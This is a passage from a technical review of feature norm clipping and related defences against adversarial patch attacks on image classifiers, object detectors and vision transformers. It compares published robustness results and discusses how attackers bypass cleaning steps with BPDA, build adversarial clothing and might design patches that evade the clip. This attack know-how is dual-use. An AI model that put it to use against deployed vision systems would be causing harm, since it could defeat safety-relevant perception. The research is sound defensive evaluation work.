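Suppose a universal perturbation triples the length of every feature vector. The average also triples, and so does the limit:

min( 3‖fᵢⱼ‖, α · 3m ) = 3 · min( ‖fᵢⱼ‖, αm )

The layer still clips the same vectors by the same proportion. It cannot detect the increase because it compares the vectors only with each other.

Tripling the length of every vector without changing its direction would do little harm, because all the class scores would grow together, apart from their offsets. A perturbation is dangerous because it lengthens the vectors by adding features, which also turn them towards a wrong class. If it does this about equally everywhere, FNC leaves the added features in almost the same proportion as before.

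Real attacks can also fall between a patch and a perfectly even perturbation. In the following calculation, k of the 49 vectors have length 500, the others have length 10, and α is 1.1.

| Long vectors | Average length | Limit | Share of the long vectors before clipping | Share after one clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 51% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 82% | 33% |
| 10 | 110 | 121 | 93% | 76% |
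| 25 | 260 | 286 | 98% | 97% |
| 49 | 500 | 550 | 100% | 100% |

Repeated clipping helps less when the long vectors occupy more of the grid. While they remain above the limit, each clip multiplies their excess over the final length by αk/49. This factor is 0.022 for a single long vector, so two or three clips remove nearly all the excess. For 25 long vectors it is 0.56. From 45 upwards it exceeds 1, and the layer no longer shortens them. However many times clipping is repeated, the long vectors' share cannot fall below the share of the grid they occupy. With 25 long vectors, it settles at about 56%.

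By the same reasoning, Yu and colleagues expect FNC to become less effective against patches that extend across much of the image in one direction, because the effect of such a patch is less concentrated along its length.

The idea of a perturbation that triples the length of a feature vector is not far-fetched. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, designed an attack specifically to produce large activations. Where lᵢ(x + δ) is the output of layer i for an image x with the pattern δ, the attacker maximises

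Σᵢ log ‖lᵢ(x + δ)‖

while keeping every value of δ within 10. In a ResNet, the sum includes the outputs of the residual blocks, which is where Yu and colleagues insert their clipping layers. The attacker can use real images for x, random noise with a similar range of values, or no image at all.

With real images, the attack changed 78% of VGG-16's labels and 67% of ResNet-152's. On VGG-16, the disturbance grew from layer to layer relative to the clean features. Mopuri and colleagues measured this disturbance at the input to the classification layer on 1,000 images and compared it with the share of labels that changed on the full ImageNet validation set.

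| Pattern | Length of the change relative to the clean feature vector | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0006 | 9% |
| Optimised without images | 0.87 | 45% |
| Optimised with random noise | 1.14 | 63% |
| Optimised with real images | 3.17 | 78% |

If the change is 3.17 times as long as the clean vector, the attacked vector must be between 2.17 and 4.17 times as long as the clean one. VGG-16 has no global average pooling, and its features no longer form a grid at this point in the network. In the convolutional layers, Mopuri and colleagues measured the length of the whole output, not of each feature vector. Their results therefore show that a dense pattern can greatly enlarge a network's features, but not how evenly it does so across the image. They did not test FNC, but Sun and colleagues later did and found that targeted universal perturbations still had a success rate of 55.9%.

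A defender could replace the moving limit with a fixed one based on clean images. This would catch a uniform tripling of the vectors' lengths, but the defender would have to choose a limit for every layer, and an attacker could still turn the vectors without lengthening them. Mopuri and colleagues suggest instead restricting how much each layer can amplify any change to its input. They tested a hybrid network whose early layers use a fixed transform with this property. Patterns computed for ResNet-18 with real images changed 39% of the hybrid network's labels, compared with 61% of VGG-13's. Patterns computed for VGG-13 changed 34% of the hybrid network's labels and 44% of ResNet-18's.

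## Tests of feature norm clipping

FNC clips a patch's long feature vectors, so tests need to measure how much damage an attacker can still do. Yu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with pre-trained ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. They attacked each network with the universal patch of Brown and colleagues and with LaVAN, using "toaster" as the target class on ImageNet and "dog" on CIFAR-10.

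The ImageNet patches cover 5% of the image. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and jschenthu's published code uses patches that cover 10% of each image, or about 10 × 10 pixels.

In every test, the attacker optimised the patch against the defended network. This takes no special effort with FNC, because gradients pass through the clipping layers. Two of the other defences clean the image before it reaches the network, and one of these has no usable gradient.

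### Getting past a cleaning step

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), which Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed in 2019, damps the regions of an image where neighbouring pixels differ most, on the assumption that a patch varies more sharply from pixel to pixel than a photograph does. An attacker can differentiate through LGS, include it in the optimisation and look for a patch smooth enough to escape the damping.

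Digital watermarking (DW), which Hayes proposed in 2018, is a defence that blanks out the most salient region of an image; it is unrelated to copyright marks. To find that region, it computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer, and removes small holes from the map. Each pixel is either blanked or kept, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't affect that decision, so the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to alter it.

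Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a way around this problem in 2018, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If g is the cleaning step and F the score that the attacker wants to raise, the attacker computes F(g(x)) with the real g but pretends, when calculating the gradient, that g leaves the image unchanged:

∇ₓ F(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z F(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. Pixel values of 123 and 124 both become 120, so the exact gradient is zero. BPDA instead uses the network's gradient at 120. If that gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps raising the value until it passes 125 and rounds to 130.

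BPDA's approximation is good when g(x) is close to x. DW blanks out a region, ideally the one the attacker controls, so BPDA can give the attacker a poor gradient estimate there. The results for DW may therefore be too favourable. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) had already demonstrated successful white-box attacks on both DW and LGS.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives clean accuracy and, for accuracy under attack, the lower of the results for the two attacks.

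| Defence | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Inception-V3, clean | Inception-V3, attacked | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 77.9% | 0.3% | 71.6% | 4.7% |
| LGS | 69.8% | 0.6% | 75.0% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 10.5% |
| DW | 42.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 30.2% | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| PatchGuard | 67.0% | 31.6% | 74.8% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% |
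| FNC, α = 1.0 | 72.4% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 58.7% | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.5% | 74.3% | 59.0% | 65.5% | 48.9% |

With α = 1.1, a ResNet-50 defended by FNC scores 59.6% against the patch of Brown and colleagues and 59.5% against LaVAN. FNC lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points, and the network keeps about 81% of the remaining accuracy under attack. Some of the loss under attack may be unavoidable, since a patch also hides part of the image. A test with a harmless patch of the same size would separate this effect from that of the adversarial pattern, but the published tables don't include one.

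How much the clean accuracy matters depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all images carries a patch, a defence gives more correct answers overall than the undefended network when

(gain on attacked images) · p > (loss on clean images) · (1 − p)

On the table's figures for ResNet-50, FNC with α = 1.1 improves overall accuracy once patches appear in about 4.5% of images. The threshold is 23% for PatchGuard, 51% for DW and 95% for LGS. DW loses so much accuracy on clean images because the most salient part of a clean photograph is usually the object the network is supposed to recognise.

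The comparison is a little unfair to *PatchGuard*, which masks the most suspicious window of the final grid. Its guarantee holds only if the window covers every location that a patch can affect, so the method is meant for networks with small receptive fields. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the window would have to cover the whole grid. Yu and colleagues set the window size to 4, presumably 4 × 4 of the 49 locations, which leaves some features for classification but loses the guarantee that is PatchGuard's main advantage.

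### CIFAR-10 and training on occlusions

The CIFAR-10 tests add Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which Yu and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for ImageNet. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik proposed DOA in 2020 as a form of adversarial training for physical attacks. For each training image, the method searches for the position where a rectangle would most increase the network's error, optimises the colours inside the rectangle to increase the error further, and then updates the weights to improve classification of the occluded image.

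| Defence | Clean | Patch of Brown and colleagues | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| LGS | 91.7% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| DW | 49.1% | 39.2% | 33.7% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.8% |
| PatchGuard | 92.5% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| FNC, α = 1.2 | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| FNC and DOA | 91.9% | 68.0% | 67.3% |

FNC's large lead over PatchGuard on ImageNet disappears on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues attribute the lead partly to FNC acting after every block, while PatchGuard acts only once, at the end. But the ResNet-110 used on CIFAR-10 has 54 residual blocks and the ResNet-50 used on ImageNet has only 16, so the advantage of acting repeatedly should have been at least as large on CIFAR-10. Image size, the number of classes or the choice of window may matter more than Yu and colleagues suggest.

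The undefended network's accuracy under attack is also surprisingly high, at about 28%. This may be partly because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show dogs, and a patch that makes the network output "dog" leaves those classifications correct. If Yu and colleagues included the dog images in the test, all the accuracy figures under attack are somewhat too high.

The best result comes from combining FNC with DOA. Against the patch of Brown and colleagues, DOA alone adds 18.8 points to the undefended accuracy and FNC alone adds 26.6. Together they add 39.9, close to the sum of 45.4, so the two defences seem to correct mostly different weaknesses. This is plausible because DOA changes which features the network relies on, while FNC limits how much any one location can contribute. Yu and colleagues attribute DOA's lower score on its own to the difference between the training rectangles and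 the test patches.

### Changing the defence and the patch

Yu and colleagues varied one element at a time, testing each variant on ResNet-50 against LaVAN patches covering 5% of the image. The baseline accuracy under attack, with α = 1.0, is 58.3%.

A larger α or fewer clipping layers raised clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack fell when α was too large or there were too few clipping layers, even though the last residual block always had one. This supports the claim that the patch's effect builds up with depth. If only the final average mattered, one strict clipping layer just before it should work about as well as sixteen layers.

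Accuracy varied more with the target class than with the attack. It was 58.3% for "toaster", 57.5% for "black swan", 63.3% for "water jug" and 55.7% for "paper towel". These results support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that FNC works for different targets. However, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can pick whichever of the 1,000 classes lowers accuracy most, so the relevant figure is the minimum across all classes. Only four were tested, so that minimum is probably below 55.7%. The derivation behind FNC suggests that accuracy may be lower for targets with unusually long weight vectors, because they need a smaller change in the features. Yu and colleagues don't give the lengths for these four.

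The tests with elongated patches check the prediction that FNC works less well when a patch extends across much of the image in one direction. With the area held constant, a patch twice as wide as it is high reduced accuracy to 58.1%, and one four times as wide as it is high reduced it to 55.4%. The change is in the predicted direction but small, and the widest patch spans only about 45% of the image's width. A strip of the same area across the full width, about 11 pixels high and 20 times as wide, would be a much stronger test.

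In the last variation, the attacker optimises a patch for a single image that must still work anywhere in it. Accuracy fell to 50.6%. The theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes the patch's effect is nearly independent of the surrounding image, which is plausible only for a universal patch. Yu and colleagues write that FNC's success here needs further investigation.

One possible explanation is that the theory's assumptions are stronger than necessary, because any small patch, universal or not, has most of its effect nearby, and the network still averages over 49 locations. Another, less favourable to the defence, is that the attacker had much more freedom but could not use it because clipping had weakened the gradients. The drop of 7.7 points is consistent with both explanations.

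Yu and colleagues show only one failure, a photograph of chocolate sauce whose texture was so faint that the patch still determined the prediction after clipping. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining 40% error comes from objects with little texture. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would make this clear.

### Larger patches, clothes, stickers and faces

Most of the later tests come from researchers who use FNC as a baseline for their own method. The most recent tests use object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. The usual score for detectors is average precision, which rises when the detector finds more objects and falls when it draws false boxes. It runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage of correct answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracies above.

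Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with patches that hide people. At the usual patch size, the detector scored 37.3 undefended and 53.0 with FNC, against patches optimised with the clipping layers in place. They then gradually enlarged the patch. At 1.5 times the original width, it covers 22.5% of a person's box rather than 10%, if the box is twice as tall as it is wide. At that size, FNC no longer gave any significant benefit against an attacker who knew about it, although the defended detector still scored over 60 against one who didn't.

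They also optimised patterns for a whole outfit of shirt and trousers. Against these, the average precision was 0.03 without a defence and 0.91 with FNC. When two people wore printed clothes designed to fool the FNC detector, it failed to detect them in 99% of frames. FNC's derivation depends on the attack being small compared with the image region that matters, so it gives no reason to expect a better result.

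*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 37.3 and 53.0 for the ordinary patch. The two papers share several authors, so they appear to report the same measurement. In additional tests with two other clothing patterns, FNC scored 6.0 and 5.8. PBCAT's own method, which retrains the detector on patches combined with faint noise over the whole image, scored 77.6 against the patch and 60.2 and 56.4 against the clothes. FNC did not lower the score on clean photographs of people, where it reached 96.8 compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector.

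*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tests FNC on classification, which gives a more direct check on the 2021 results. It introduces DIFFender, which finds and repaints patches with an image generator, and compares it with FNC and other defences. The test used 512 ImageNet images that the undefended networks classified correctly before the attack. With FNC, Inception-V3 classified 61.3% of them correctly against the patch of Brown and colleagues and 64.8% against LaVAN. With DIFFender, it classified 88.3% and 71.9% correctly.

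The selection of images makes this test easier than that of Yu and colleagues, so these figures are not equivalent to their 59%, though they look similar. In the 2021 results, FNC's accuracy under attack was about 77% of the undefended network's clean accuracy, so one would expect at most about 77% here. The figures may be lower because the 2024 attack was stronger or because the attacker fitted each patch to one image. The single-image result on ResNet-50, converted in the same way, is about 66%.

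The two papers disagree far more about the competing defences. Against the patch of Brown and colleagues on Inception-V3, LGS scored about 1% in 2021 and 55.5% in 2024, while DW fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. The 2024 attacks used BPDA for gradients, whereas Yu and colleagues differentiated LGS exactly, which may explain why LGS looks so much better in the later paper. Published robustness figures evidently depend heavily on how carefully the testers attacked each defence.

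FNC's benefit also varied with the network and the task. On Swin-S, a vision transformer, it kept only 6.3% and 7.4%. On a face recognition network, it lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 39.8% against one attack and from 42.8% to 39.3% against an attack with realistic stickers.

FNC also performed poorly against stickers on traffic signs. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023), ResNet-50 with FNC scored 84.1% when optimised patches covered 5% of the sign images, but 57.1% when the attacker used a realistic sticker of the same size. On Inception-V3, FNC lowered accuracy against stickers from 49.6% to 46.3%. In a sticker attack, the attacker chooses a harmful position for an ordinary picture. The picture may cover or imitate part of the sign without producing especially long feature vectors.

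The results for optimised patches in that paper are probably too optimistic, because LGS scored 82.4% in the same test, about as well as it does when the attacker ignores it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that LGS raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 46 to 81 against patches made for the undefended detector. But when Li, Zhu and colleagues tested LGS against an attacker who knew about it, the same type of detector scored 24 with LGS and 37 without it.

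The traffic sign tests also include VGG19, which does not average its final grid, so FNC's derivation does not apply to it. FNC still raised VGG19's accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch from 19.4% to 65.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 97.0% to 77.5%.

### Robust network or hindered optimiser?

Clipping reduces the gradient of every vector it shortens. If each of ResNet-50's 16 clipping layers shortened the patch's vectors by a fifth, and nothing in between made up for it, the gradient reaching the patch would shrink to

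0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03

or 3% of its former size. Using only the gradient's sign, or rescaling it, solves this for one image. For a universal patch some of the problem remains, because the attacker averages the gradients of many images, and those in which FNC clips the patch most heavily contribute least to the average.

So a high accuracy under attack can mean that no effective patch exists or that the optimiser failed to find one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew up a list of warning signs for the second case after breaking a series of published defences. Three of them apply here:

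- A patch made for the undefended network does more damage than one made for the defended network.
- Giving the attacker more room does not eventually bring accuracy close to zero.
- An attack that uses no gradients beats one that does.

Yu and colleagues report none of these checks for FNC. Their main paper also does not give the number of optimisation steps or the step size.

The detector tests of Zhang and colleagues check for the first two signs, and FNC shows neither. Clothes made for the undefended Faster R-CNN left the FNC detector with an average precision of 7.59, while clothes made with the clipping layers in place reduced it to 0.91, so the gradients were good enough to improve the attack. Enlarging the patch also removed the benefit of FNC, as it should. This is fairly reassuring, though an optimiser that works well for a whole outfit may still work poorly for a small square.

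The evidence on the third sign is less reassuring. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* tested FNC on Inception-V3, and accuracy was lower against stickers placed without any knowledge of FNC (46.5%) than against the gradient attacks (61.3% and 64.8%). On the undefended network the stickers were the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 39.8%, compared with at most 8.2% for the gradient attacks. But the sticker attacker searches for a good position in each picture, which a universal attacker can't do. DIFFender, which doesn't clip anything, shows the same reversal, with 53.5% against the stickers and 88.3% and 71.9% against the gradient attacks. The stickers may just be a different kind of attack that several defences handle badly.

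A more direct experiment would apply BPDA to the clipping layers. The attacker would clip normally in the forward pass but ignore the shrinking effect when computing gradients. If accuracy on ResNet-50 then fell far below 59.5%, much of FNC's apparent robustness would have come from poor optimisation of the attack. Longer attacks and restarts from many random patches would also test this.

### Attacks designed against the clip

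Both attacks in the 2021 tests optimise an ordinary target objective. That is less of a gap than it sounds. An optimiser working on the defended network already favours any patch that succeeds there, including one whose vectors stay below the limit. It may not find such a patch by itself, however, especially if the search starts in a region where FNC clips heavily. An attacker could steer it with a penalty:

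maxₚ E[ F(ŷ | x̂) − F(ỹ | x̂) − λ Σ max(0, ‖fᵢⱼ‖ − αm) ]

Here ŷ is the target, ỹ is the label of the clean image, and the sum runs over all locations and clipping layers. The first two terms are LaVAN's objective. The penalty, with weight λ, discourages vectors longer than the limit αm. Clipping does not change vectors below this limit, so their gradients pass through at full strength. Yu and colleagues did not test this attack or a variant that rewards raising the average length m, which would also raise the limit for the patch.

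Attackers have already built patches that avoid other conspicuous properties. *IAP* (2025) describes a barely visible patch that gets past six defences, including DW. The paper did not test FNC, and a patch that people overlook may still produce feature vectors with large norms.

An attack with several patches at once would be a natural test of FNC's theory. The estimated minimum of 2.2 for the ratio R on ResNet-50 depends on the share of the patch's effect that falls on a single location. If the attacker splits the same area into two patches far apart, that share roughly halves, and the minimum drops to about 1.1. Four patches spread over the picture could bring it close to 0.71, the value for a perfectly even effect, where the theory no longer predicts unusually long vectors. However, the attacker still needs the same total effect, and it is unclear whether smaller patches can produce it.

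*SpaNN* reports that most patch defences assume a single patch per image or per object, and that even those able to handle more have rarely been tested against them. It compares 3,334 clean ImageNet images with versions carrying one, two and four patches. In ResNet-50's activations, the number of strongly active locations and the way they cluster differed visibly between clean and attacked images, whatever the number of patches. Splitting the attack across several patches therefore did not hide it in the features measured. But the patches were not optimised to avoid strong activations, and the network had no clipping layers, so the experiment does not show how well FNC would work against several patches optimised to work together.

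## From classifiers to object detectors and vision transformers

A feature norm clipping layer shortens all vectors above its limit to the same length, however long they were. An attacker who exceeds the limit therefore gains almost nothing but also loses nothing. Feature norm suppressing (FNS), which Yu and colleagues published in print in January 2025, replaces this hard clipping with a family of functions and extends the defence to object detectors. An overlapping group of researchers has applied the idea to vision transformers, where very long feature vectors are common even on clean images.

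### Three ways to shorten a long vector

jschenthu's published code has three variants: FNS-C (clipping, which continues the 2021 layer), FNS-E (exponential) and FNS-G (Gaussian). Each takes a strength d and a threshold α, which is again a multiple of the average length m.

| Variant | Strength d | α on CIFAR-10 | α on ImageNet | α on VOC 2007 (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNS-C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
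| FNS-E | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| FNS-G | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.4 |

The code's documentation lists these settings without the formulas, but it does contain a clue. FNS-C and FNS-E run the same script, and only the settings differ, so the exponential function must turn into plain clipping when d = 1. One function with this property, for a vector f longer than αm, gives the output g the length

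‖g‖ = αm · (αm / ‖f‖)^(d − 1)

With d = 1 the exponent is zero and the length is αm, as in clipping. With d = 1.5 the output gets shorter as the input gets longer. A bell curve that starts from the same limit would be

‖g‖ = αm · exp( −(‖f‖/αm − 1)² / 2d² )

Both formulas are reconstructions for illustration and may differ from those in the journal article. The table shows their results, with the ImageNet settings, for a grid in which 48 vectors have length 10 and the patch produces one longer vector.

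| Length of the patch's vector | After clipping | After the exponential function | After the Gaussian function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Functions of this shape would remove most of the incentive to produce long vectors, because vectors that are too long would reduce the patch's influence. They would also ease the problem of the moving limit. With a patch vector of length 50,000, the patch accounts for about 70% of the combined length after a single clip, but would account for only about 28% with the exponential function.

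The drawback appears on clean images, where the longest vectors often belong to the object. In the earlier example, where the object fills half the grid, clipping leaves it with 69% of the combined length, and the exponential function would leave it with 67%. The difference is small, and the slightly higher thresholds for FNS-E and FNS-G may be meant to limit it.

A falling function would also change the gradient available to an attacker's optimiser. With clipping, the gradient contains almost no information about the vector's length, while with the exponential function it would lead the optimiser to shorten the vector. The Gaussian function could hinder the optimiser, because it reduces a vector of length 100 almost to zero and the gradient shrinks with it. A search that starts from a patch producing such a vector could stall, so high accuracy with FNS-G would need especially careful attack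 tests. The documentation gives commands for running the attacks, but the public repository does not include Yu and colleagues' scores for the three variants, for classifiers or for detectors.

### Patches that make objects vanish

A detector proposes many boxes, gives each a score for whether it contains an object, and discards those with low scores. In a vanishing attack, also called a hiding attack, the attacker puts a patch on an object so that the detector no longer reports it. A common way to compute the patch is to solve

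minₚ E[ max_b s_b(x̂) ]

where s_b is the object score of box b and x̂ the patched image. The minimum pushes down even the most confident box.

The derivation behind feature norm clipping (FNC) does not cover patches that hide objects from a detector, because a detector does not average features over the whole image before it scores a box. Such a patch is also placed on the object itself, so it only has to outweigh nearby features.

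An attack that hides objects from a detector may not need to add anything to the features. Suppose the detector computes the object score at a location as f · w + b, where f is the feature vector, w the weights and b the bias. An attacker can lower the score with a long f that points away from w, and a norm limit would weaken that attack. But the attacker can also erase the evidence for the object, which requires no long vector, so that f · w shrinks towards zero and only b remains. Since most locations in most pictures contain no object, b tends to be negative, and that is enough for the detector to discard the box.

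Filters that usually give large values dominate the plain feature norm, so for detectors FNS uses a different measure of length, the channel-aware norm. Suppose one filter's usual value is 100, another's is 1, and a patch raises the second to 20. The plain norm grows only from 100 to 102, which is too small an increase for any threshold to catch. If each value is first divided by its filter's usual value, the norm grows from 1.4 to 20. This is only one way to take the channels into account, and the public documentation does not define the measure that FNS uses.

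The detector test uses VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with objects from 20 classes. The images are 416 pixels wide after padding and resizing, and the patch covers 8% of each, or about 118 × 118 pixels if it is square. The thresholds of 1.35 to 1.4 are looser than those used on ImageNet, possibly because a detector needs the contrast between objects and background to place its boxes, and a strict limit reduces that contrast.

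There is also no independent evidence on FNS for detectors. The supplement to Zheng and colleagues' benchmark describes ten defences, but not FNS. The most similar one is Zmask, by Rossolini and colleagues, which masks image regions with unusual internal activations. Zheng and colleagues tested it against an appearing attack, in which a patch makes the detector report a person in a picture without people, so a lower score is better. Zmask reduced the score from 35.4 to 6.5 on YOLOv2, the detector they had made the patch for, but the score rose from 3.0 to 12.0 on SSD, where the patch had hardly worked.

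Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main factor, because several defences that do well against hiding patches also do well against appearing ones. However, none of the ten defences limits feature norms, so the finding may not carry over to FNS. One would expect defences based on strong activations to handle appearing patches better than hiding ones, because an appearing patch has to create evidence for an object.

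### How a transformer lets one tile outweigh the rest

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each into a vector called a token. A common model, ViT-B/16, uses 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels and adds a class token, from which it reads the label at the end. In each layer, every token collects information from all the others by a process called attention. The network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each token, and token i then receives

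Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √D) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √D)

Here D is the number of entries in a key. The weights aᵢⱼ form the attention matrix. Each row sums to 1 and shows how one token divides its attention, and each column shows how much attention one token receives.

If all the keys match a query equally well, each of the 197 tokens receives 0.5% of the attention. But the exponential function magnifies differences, so a key that scores 8 points above the others receives 94%. Unlike the fixed weights of global average pooling, these weights depend on the content, so a patch can dominate by attracting attention.

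*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes attacks that do this deliberately, by steering the queries of all tokens towards a single key under the patch. A patch covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one tile in a 224 × 224 image, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. The same approach brought the average precision of DETR, a detector with attention layers, below 3. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes patches of 1% to 3% that reduce accuracy to 0%.

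### Restricting the attention matrix

In *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (2023), Hongwei Yu, Chen and colleagues looked for a transformer equivalent of the large-norm feature vectors that FNC clips. Cheng Yu, the first author of the FNC and FNS papers, is a co-author. The team found that adversarial patches usually give their tokens a large norm in the shallow layers (the first few of the network), and that these tokens then receive an abnormal amount of attention. Their defence restricts the attention matrix without changing the tokens' norms.

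A good reason for this choice is that the standard transformer block, as described in *STRAP-ViT* (2026), applies layer normalisation before attention. Layer normalisation subtracts the token's mean from each of its values and divides the results by their spread. A token and a copy three times as long are the same after this step, and so are their keys. Shortening a token without changing its direction, as FNC does, would therefore have practically no effect on the attention it receives in the next block. The long tokens that Hongwei Yu and colleagues observed presumably attract attention because a few very large values also give them an unusual direction. Layer normalisation may help explain why the transformer Swin-S kept only 6% to 7% accuracy with FNC in DIFFender's tests.

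The paper's public abstract does not define the restriction, but a simple example shows what such an operation has to deal with:

1. Compute the attention matrix as usual.
2. Find tokens that receive far more than the average weight, for example more than five times 0.5%, or about 2.5%.
3. Reduce the excess weights to this limit.
4. Rescale each row so that it adds up to 1 again.

Suppose the patch's token holds 94% of an attention row, the other 196 tokens share about 6%, and clipping cuts the patch to 2.5%. Rescaling the whole row afterwards raises the patch back to 29%. To keep it at 2.5%, the defender has to give all the freed weight to the other tokens, multiplying their weights by about 16. This recovers the image content but also amplifies any noise in those small weights.

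Hongwei Yu and colleagues report that their restriction improves robustness to white-box universal patches on ImageNet while keeping "satisfactory" accuracy on clean images. The abstract gives neither percentages nor the patch size. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether the method works better on transformers than FNC does on convolutional networks, or how accurate it remains on clean images.

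### Long tokens on clean images

FNC and the restriction on attention both treat an extreme token as a sign of an attack, but many transformers also produce extreme tokens on ordinary photographs. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of tokens on such photographs have roughly ten times the norm of the rest. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, most tokens had norms below 100, and 2.37% had norms above 150.

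These tokens come from tiles that closely resemble their neighbours, such as a patch of plain sky. Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contain by training simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could recover the tile's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. But a classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one long token, compared with 17.1% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network discards the redundant local content of these tiles and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

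FNC would shorten these tokens severely. If 2% of tokens have length 10 and the others have length 1, the average is 1.18 and the limit with α = 1.1 is 1.3, so the long tokens lose 87% of their length. In the earlier example of a convolutional network, the same setting shortens an object's vectors by about a quarter.

Whether this matters depends on how the network uses the tokens' length. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long tokens of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to a handful of neurons, fewer than ten in the layer where the tokens appear. Setting these neurons to zero reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. With the neurons still at zero, they gave every attention layer one extra key and value, fixed at the average that a long token would have supplied. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the network still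 had no long tokens.

The network therefore depends on the effect that long tokens have on attention, but not on the long tokens themselves. This is a problem for restricting the attention matrix, which acts directly on that effect. It is less clearly a problem for limiting the norm. Setting neurons to zero changes both a token's direction and its length, while clipping preserves the direction, and layer normalisation then removes most of the difference in length. The 15.7-point loss reported by Jiang and colleagues is therefore evidence against suppressing these tokens altogether, but a poor estimate of the loss FNC would cause.

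Hongwei Yu and colleagues observed the patch's large norms in shallow layers, whereas naturally large norms appear later. They emerge around layer 15 of 40 in the DINOv2 network that Darcet and colleagues studied, and after layer 6 of 12 in the OpenCLIP network that Jiang and colleagues studied. A restriction applied only in the first few layers could therefore stop a patch from gaining attention there and leave the network's naturally large-norm tokens intact. An attacker who knows this would try to gain attention in later layers, where a single dominant token is normal and would not stand out.

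DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, does not produce high-norm tokens, and only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes do. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), the original claim was that these tokens appear in models with more than 300 million parameters. But *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* found them in DeiT-III Small, which has only about 22 million, so a defender has to measure norms on clean images first, even for a small model.

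### Attacks that shorten tokens

There is also evidence that some attacks on transformers have the opposite effect. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) compares the largest activations on clean and attacked images. In the large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, attacks greatly reduced these activations. A norm limit would not help against such attacks, because they suppress activations that the network relies on. The paper's defence adds extra tokens to the input, which returned DINOv2's activations to their usual level but raised OpenCLIP's even further. The result concerns adversarial attacks in general, and universal patches may behave differently.

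Jiang and colleagues also used long tokens as a defence. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, can mistake an object for whatever is written on it. It did so on 50.5% of about 1,000 photographs with misleading words. They located the text with character recognition software and activated the neurons that produce long tokens at those tiles. This erased the local content of the tokens there, and the error rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the text (7.6%).

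This reverses FNC's reasoning, since in a convolutional network the feature vector with the large norm carries the patch's effect. The method is not yet a defence against universal patches. It needs the location of the words as input, and the words were ordinary writing that had not been optimised against the network.

Removing high-norm tokens one at a time does not solve the problem either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when these tokens are masked, other tokens develop high norms in their place, in a roughly fixed order. A defence that masks only the highest-norm token may therefore cause another token's norm to grow.

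Newer patch defences for transformers mostly look for other signs of an attack. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) smooths suspicious regions with a median filter, which replaces a value with a typical one from its surroundings. Its accuracy was 79.8% on clean ImageNet images and 46.3% on images with four LaVAN patches, each covering 1% of the image. *STRAP-ViT* picks out tokens whose statistics differ from those of clean tokens and applies random transformations to them. Its reported accuracy under attack is within 2 to 3 points of its clean accuracy, a far smaller drop than *Filtered-ViT*'s, though the two were tested against different attacks.

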